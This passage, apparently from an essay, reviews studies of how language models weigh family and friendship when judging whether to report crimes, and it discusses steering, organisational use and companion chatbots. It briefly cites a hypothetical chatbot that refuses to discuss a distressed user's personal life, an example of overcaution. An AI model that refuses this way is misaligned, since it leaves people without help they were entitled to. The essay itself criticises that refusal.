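Each prompt described a crime and how close the offender was to another person, usually a witness. The offender could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000. The prompt ended with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?", each followed by "in that situation".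 The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The researchers gave six models 1,296 prompts, with 27 wordings for each combination of question, severity and closeness.

On average, more than 90 per cent of the answers favoured reporting the offender when the question was whether it was right or whether "you" would do it, but only about half did when the question was what people do. Answers favoured reporting less often as the offender became closer, but mainly in the predictions about people. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for breaking into a house and stealing the valuables, but predicted that people wouldn't do it because they would be torn between the law and their loyalty.

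Kim and colleagues conclude that models can predict how relationships affect people but follow rigid rules when making their own decisions. They worry that such models will give advice that seems detached from how people live. This may be true, but the questions they asked the models don't show it.

In the main wording, somebody witnesses a burglary committed by "their best friend", and the question is whether "you" report it. If "you" means the model, it has no tie to the burglar, and neither would a human reader. Hardly anyone thinks strangers should be lenient with a burglar because he is somebody's friend, so a person who believed strongly in loyalty to friends could still answer yes every time.

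A model might instead take "you" as an instruction to imagine being the witness. The conclusion about rigid rules would then be more plausible, because the model would be reporting someone it imagined as its own friend. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which reading a model adopted, and different models may have read the question differently.

Kim and colleagues tried two other wordings to check that the results didn't depend on how the question was phrased. These are even less clear than the first because they mention no witness. In one, "someone" is breaking into a house and "the one responsible is their best friend". "Their" could refer to the householder, and in the assaults it could easily refer to the victim. None of the three wordings makes the offender "your best friend", which is the obvious way to test whether a model would give weight to a friendship of its own.

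Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas asked about "your family", which made the relationship the model's own, and most models then became somewhat more willing to break a rule. So it isn't generally true that models ignore relationships when they choose for themselves. The two studies still aren't directly comparable, because rescuing a kidnapped brother is easier to defend than covering up his burglary. A model could do the first and refuse the second without being inconsistent. Kim and colleagues' experiment would be worth repeating with only "their" changed to "your".

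A model that says reporting a guilty friend is right, but predicts that people often won't do it, isn't contradicting itself. It has made a moral judgment and a factual one, and both could be correct. Soter and colleagues found that people expect to protect guilty friends more than they think they should.

It is less clear what a model's answer to "Do you report it?" measures. A chatbot that can only exchange messages can't go to the police, so it has no past behaviour to consult or action to plan. It may treat the question as another way of asking what is right, which would explain why the answers to the two questions look so similar. DeepSeek's model gave usable answers to only 82 per cent of these questions, compared with more than 99 per cent of the others. Kim and colleagues attribute unusable answers mainly to technical errors, but such errors should affect all three questions about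 equally.

### How well do the models predict people?

The models correctly predict that people are less willing to report friends and relatives than strangers. To check how accurate the predictions are, Kim and colleagues had four annotators judge 80 of the cases. The models' answers correlated strongly with the annotators', at an average rank correlation of 0.94.

But the annotators judged whether each case should be reported, while the models predicted whether people do report it. Agreement between the two can't show that the models predict behaviour accurately, because in these cases what people do differs from what they think is right. Both sets of answers would also tend to shift towards reporting as the crimes became more severe, which could produce a high correlation by itself. All four annotators gave the same answer in only 61 per cent of cases, and four people are too few to generalise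 from. Kim and colleagues describe the annotators as hired in one part of the paper and as members of the research team in another. They also list the lack of human responses among the study's limitations.

### The reasons models give

Whether a model's answers shift or stay the same doesn't show how it reasoned. When a model becomes more willing to kill the gang's leader to save "your family", the relationship has affected its verdict, but the model may not have treated the relationship as a reason, as relational reasoning requires. Sauter and Schirmer measured only verdicts, while Kim and colleagues also collected reasons and classified them by counting words.

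The researchers used a dictionary that assigns words to moral values such as care, fairness, authority and loyalty. A typical answer contained about six words from the dictionary. Answers about what people do contained a larger share of loyalty words than answers about what is right, and the share was higher when the offender had a closer relationship to the witness.

The dictionary probably explains some of this. It counts "family" as a loyalty word but not "friend", so an answer about a guilty brother can score higher for loyalty than the same answer about a guilty friend. "Theft" and "fraud" count towards fairness, so a model can raise its fairness score by naming the crime. "Betraying" counts as loyalty but "betrayal" as fairness. When o3-mini judged the burglary by the best friend, it wrote that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, which scored zero for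 loyalty even though it is directly about how much loyalty should count.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a program that rates whole passages for their moral content, and found similar patterns. This makes it more likely that the models really discussed loyalty more when predicting what people do. But the explanation a model writes may still not describe what produced its answer. In these experiments the model gave its verdict before its reason, so the reason could be a justification for a choice it had already made, as people's reasons can be too.

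Some newer models can work through a problem step by step before they answer. Sauter and Schirmer turned this feature off in their main experiment, then turned it on for two models. Step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the effect of relationships, from 0.047 to 0.033 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.061 to 0.051 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. So there is little sign that these models neglect relationships only because they answer without reasoning first.

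### Why might models favour rules?

Post-training is the most commonly suspected cause. In this stage, developers adjust a model after its initial training on text, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Raters may prefer answers that sound principled, so a model could learn to say that it would always report a crime. There is little evidence for this hypothesis.

Kim and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo, a family of openly available models, that differed in size and type of post-training. Two of them judged reporting right in 77 and 84 per cent of answers, predicted that people would report in only 13 and 11 per cent, and chose reporting for "you" in 61 and 53 per cent, so their own choices fell between their moral judgments and their predictions. Another version showed the reverse of the usual pattern, predicting that people would report in 75 per cent of cases but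 judging it right in only 58 per cent. Models from one family can differ a great deal, but all four had gone through some post-training, so the comparison can't show how they would have answered without it.

Sauter and Schirmer suspect that models imitate patterns in language without understanding why a relationship matters. This would fit the models' tendency to react to a family tie where people think a professional duty settles the question. But it is only a hypothesis, because a model that understood relationships and had learned unusual views about them could give the same answers.

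The models in both studies are also getting old. Sauter and Schirmer ran theirs in November 2025, ranging from Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, none of them newer than 2025. Companies have since released more capable models, which may weigh relationships differently. Sauter and Schirmer's results are too mixed to predict this with confidence. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to the altered versions than those companies' older models did, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more.

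### Should models copy people?

Even a perfect match with human judgment wouldn't show that a model gives relationships the right weight. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating people's answers as an ideal, since a model that copies people will copy their biases too. A model trained on what people do would protect guilty friends more than most people think anyone should. Training it on what people think they should do would avoid this, but it would still have to favor some people's views over others', since Americans and Japanese, for example, disagree about whether reporting a friend is disloyal.

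Sauter and Schirmer describe three policies that developers could adopt. A model could refuse to answer moral dilemmas, apply the same rules whatever the context, or respond to context roughly as people do. They consider refusal inadequate, because users can often get around it by rephrasing the question and because people increasingly use models to help make decisions. Fixed rules treat identical cases identically, but a model that follows them may overlook something important. The third policy requires someone to decide which people's responses the model should resemble.

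None of these policies can be right for every model, because models do different jobs. Earp and others had tested the relational norms model on bosses, spouses and roommates. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) extend it to AI systems that act as tutors, assistants or companions. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot about being lonely and depressed and having nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This would be a serious failure in a mental health app, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser.

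The example is persuasive about the mental health app and less so about the tutor. A human maths tutor whose pupil said this would probably put the algebra aside for a few minutes and make sure the pupil knew where to get help. People owe this much to anyone in distress, whatever their job. A role can add duties, and can limit how long the tutor should spend on a pupil's private troubles, but it can't make ignoring an emergency acceptable.

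The relational norms model also describes what people expect without showing whether those expectations are right. In some societies people expect an assistant to obey without question, but that alone is no reason to build one that does. For a model, as for the manager, one has to ask whose relationships are at stake and why they should count.

### Advising someone about their own family

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother has been padding his travel expenses and asks whether she should report him. The model has no personal reason to favour the brother, but it should still take her relationship with him into account. Being his sister may be a reason to talk to him before going to his employer, and an adviser who leaves this out gives her an incomplete answer.

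How much weight the reason deserves depends on the facts. If he has claimed $20 too much, most people would probably think a quiet word is enough. If he has taken $20,000 and a colleague is about to lose her job over it, the colleague's claim is much stronger. A good adviser would ask about these facts before recommending anything. Neither study tested whether the models would ask, since both required them to choose between two options immediately.

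An adviser could also help her notice the difference between what she would do and what she thinks she should do. People in Weidman and colleagues' studies became less inclined to protect the offender when they thought about such a situation in the third person. A model can only assess her situation from outside. Its advice may therefore help counter panic or wishful thinking, but the model may also underestimate what she would lose by turning her brother in.

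One objection to letting a model consider family ties is that it has only the user's account. Suppose a user's brother has harmed a colleague. She can explain that he has small children and has been under terrible stress, but the colleague isn't in the conversation. A model that gives weight to whatever relationship the user describes could end up routinely excusing users' relatives. This is a good reason for the model to raise the colleague's interests itself, but it can do that without ignoring the brother.

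Another objection is that a friend who advises covering for a brother affects one case, but a popular model may give the same advice to millions of people. Its habits therefore work more like a law than a friend's opinion. Han Fei's story, in which people stopped reporting crimes after the state punished a son for betraying his father, shows what could go wrong if every adviser favoured loyalty. But a model that told millions of people to report their relatives for every small offence would probably make families more suspicious of one another. The scale of a model's influence is a reason for it to be careful about favouring either loyalty or reporting. It could, for example, explain the considerations on each side of a minor case and leave the decision to the user, but say plainly that she shouldn't help to hide a serious assault.

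### Acting for an organisation

Like a manager, a model that sorts job applications or drafts a list of layoffs is spending an organisation's money. It has no relatives to favour, which removes one source of nepotism, but the people who instruct it do. If the manager mentions while describing the two groups that one of the contractors is an old friend, the model should not let this affect the list. Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest that even a few words of such detail can affect a model's choice.

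The nine years of service are a tie to the firm, so the model may count them if the firm has decided that service counts or has made promises about it. A model usually can't learn this from the personnel file, which may show when people joined but not what anyone told them about their future, so the firm has to tell the model about any such decision or promise. If it doesn't, the model should probably ask before it ranks anyone.

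Developers can partly adjust how much weight a model gives a relationship, most simply by giving it a standing instruction. Sauter and Schirmer tried one instruction to treat everyone as having equal standing regardless of family ties, and another to recognise deeper obligations to those close to us.

They also tried activation steering, which changes the model's internal calculations. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for an original dilemma and for its relational version and subtracted one from the other. They did this for many dilemmas and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the relationship had changed the model's answer. The resulting list roughly represents "someone close is involved". Adding a multiple of it to the model's calculations made relationships matter more, and subtracting it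 made them matter less.

The researchers varied the multiple from −5 to 5, and each step changed the effect of a relationship by about 0.017. The effect without steering was about 0.06, so subtracting a large enough multiple cancelled it on average. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about three percentage points. But they tried this on only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

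Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to be less sensitive to relationships, and a personal assistant more sensitive. A single setting seems too crude for an organisation. The differences came from dilemmas about relatives, friends and other people close to the decision-maker, and nobody has shown that one could remove the influence of the manager's old friend without changing the weight given to nine years of service. An organisation can more easily make that distinction with a standing instruction to ignore personal ties and count service to the firm, although a model may not follow it reliably.

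A firm can make a model's decisions easier to check by giving it a rule that counts relationships openly. Under the US government's layoff rules, for example, an employee can check whether her agency has counted her years of service correctly. A model that ignores relationships altogether is also easier to check, and some people will prefer it for that reason. Checking is especially useful where the people affected can't see how the model reached its decision. Decisions are hard to check when a model gives relationships weight without disclosing it, and that weight can favour strangers as easily as friends.

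### Playing the part of a friend

Companion chatbots raise a different problem because users may feel they have a relationship with the model itself. People expect some partiality from their friends, so a companion chatbot might seem to owe its user the same.

Earp and colleagues point out that AI systems probably lack conscious experience and don't get tired. An AI companion can listen at three in the morning, and to a million other users at the same time. This makes it more dependable than most friends, but it gives up nothing by listening. When a friend stays up with you, you value it partly because she would rather have gone to bed. Earp and colleagues also describe these relationships as layered, because a company stands between the user and the model and shapes what the model does.

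It is hard to say whether a relationship with an AI companion is communal or an exchange, because the relationship involves both the companion and the company that runs it. The companion asks for nothing in return for its sympathy, which looks communal, but the company may charge a monthly fee and end the sympathy when the payments stop. Clark and Mills argued that communal norms differ from exchange norms even when people follow communal norms for selfish reasons, so the company's interest in profit doesn't by itself make the companion's kindness fake. But a friend who needs money can still decide to put you first, while a companion's behavior depends on the version the company is currently running.

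An update to the companion app Replika stopped it from returning users' sexual advances. Some users were badly upset, and some thought the change had harmed the companion as well. If models have no welfare, these users were wrong about the companion, but their own distress was real. The company had invited users to rely on the companion and then changed it, so they have the same kind of complaint against the company as an employee who relied on her firm's assurances has against her firm. At a minimum, a company that sells companionship should probably warn people before it changes or closes the service, and help those who depend on it.

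Whether a companion should take its user's side against other people is a separate question. A user might confess to stealing a stranger's phone and ask for help with a story for the police. Some human friends would lie for him. On Scheffler's account, a human friend has good reason to value the friendship, which could create a special obligation to him, though perhaps not an obligation to lie. A model without experiences probably cannot value a friendship. Metz's theory has the same difficulty, since harmony requires people to care about each other's welfare.

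Goodin's theory that special duties are a way of dividing up work fits a companion better. A company can give a model the job of looking after one user, and the model should then remember what he has told it and pay attention to his troubles. But a doctor's duty to her own patients doesn't allow her to steal medicine from another doctor's patients. On this view, the companion could encourage the user to return the phone and help him think about what to say, but it shouldn't help him deceive the police.

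Some users would probably confide less in a companion like this, and a lonely person who loses his only listener is worse off. But the companion could refuse to help with the false story for the police and still keep the conversation private, as many good friends would. If the company intends to pass on some information, such as threats to kill someone, it should tell users before they confide.

A harder objection is that partiality towards the user might be bad for the user. Earp and colleagues worry that AI companions could encourage unhealthy dependence, or expectations that human partners can't meet. A companion that always took a married man's side in arguments with his wife would be pleasant to talk to but could damage his marriage. The company's interests can differ from his, because a man who has quarrelled with everyone else may spend more time with the app. A companion that cared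 about him, or did what caring would require, would sometimes tell him that his wife had a point.
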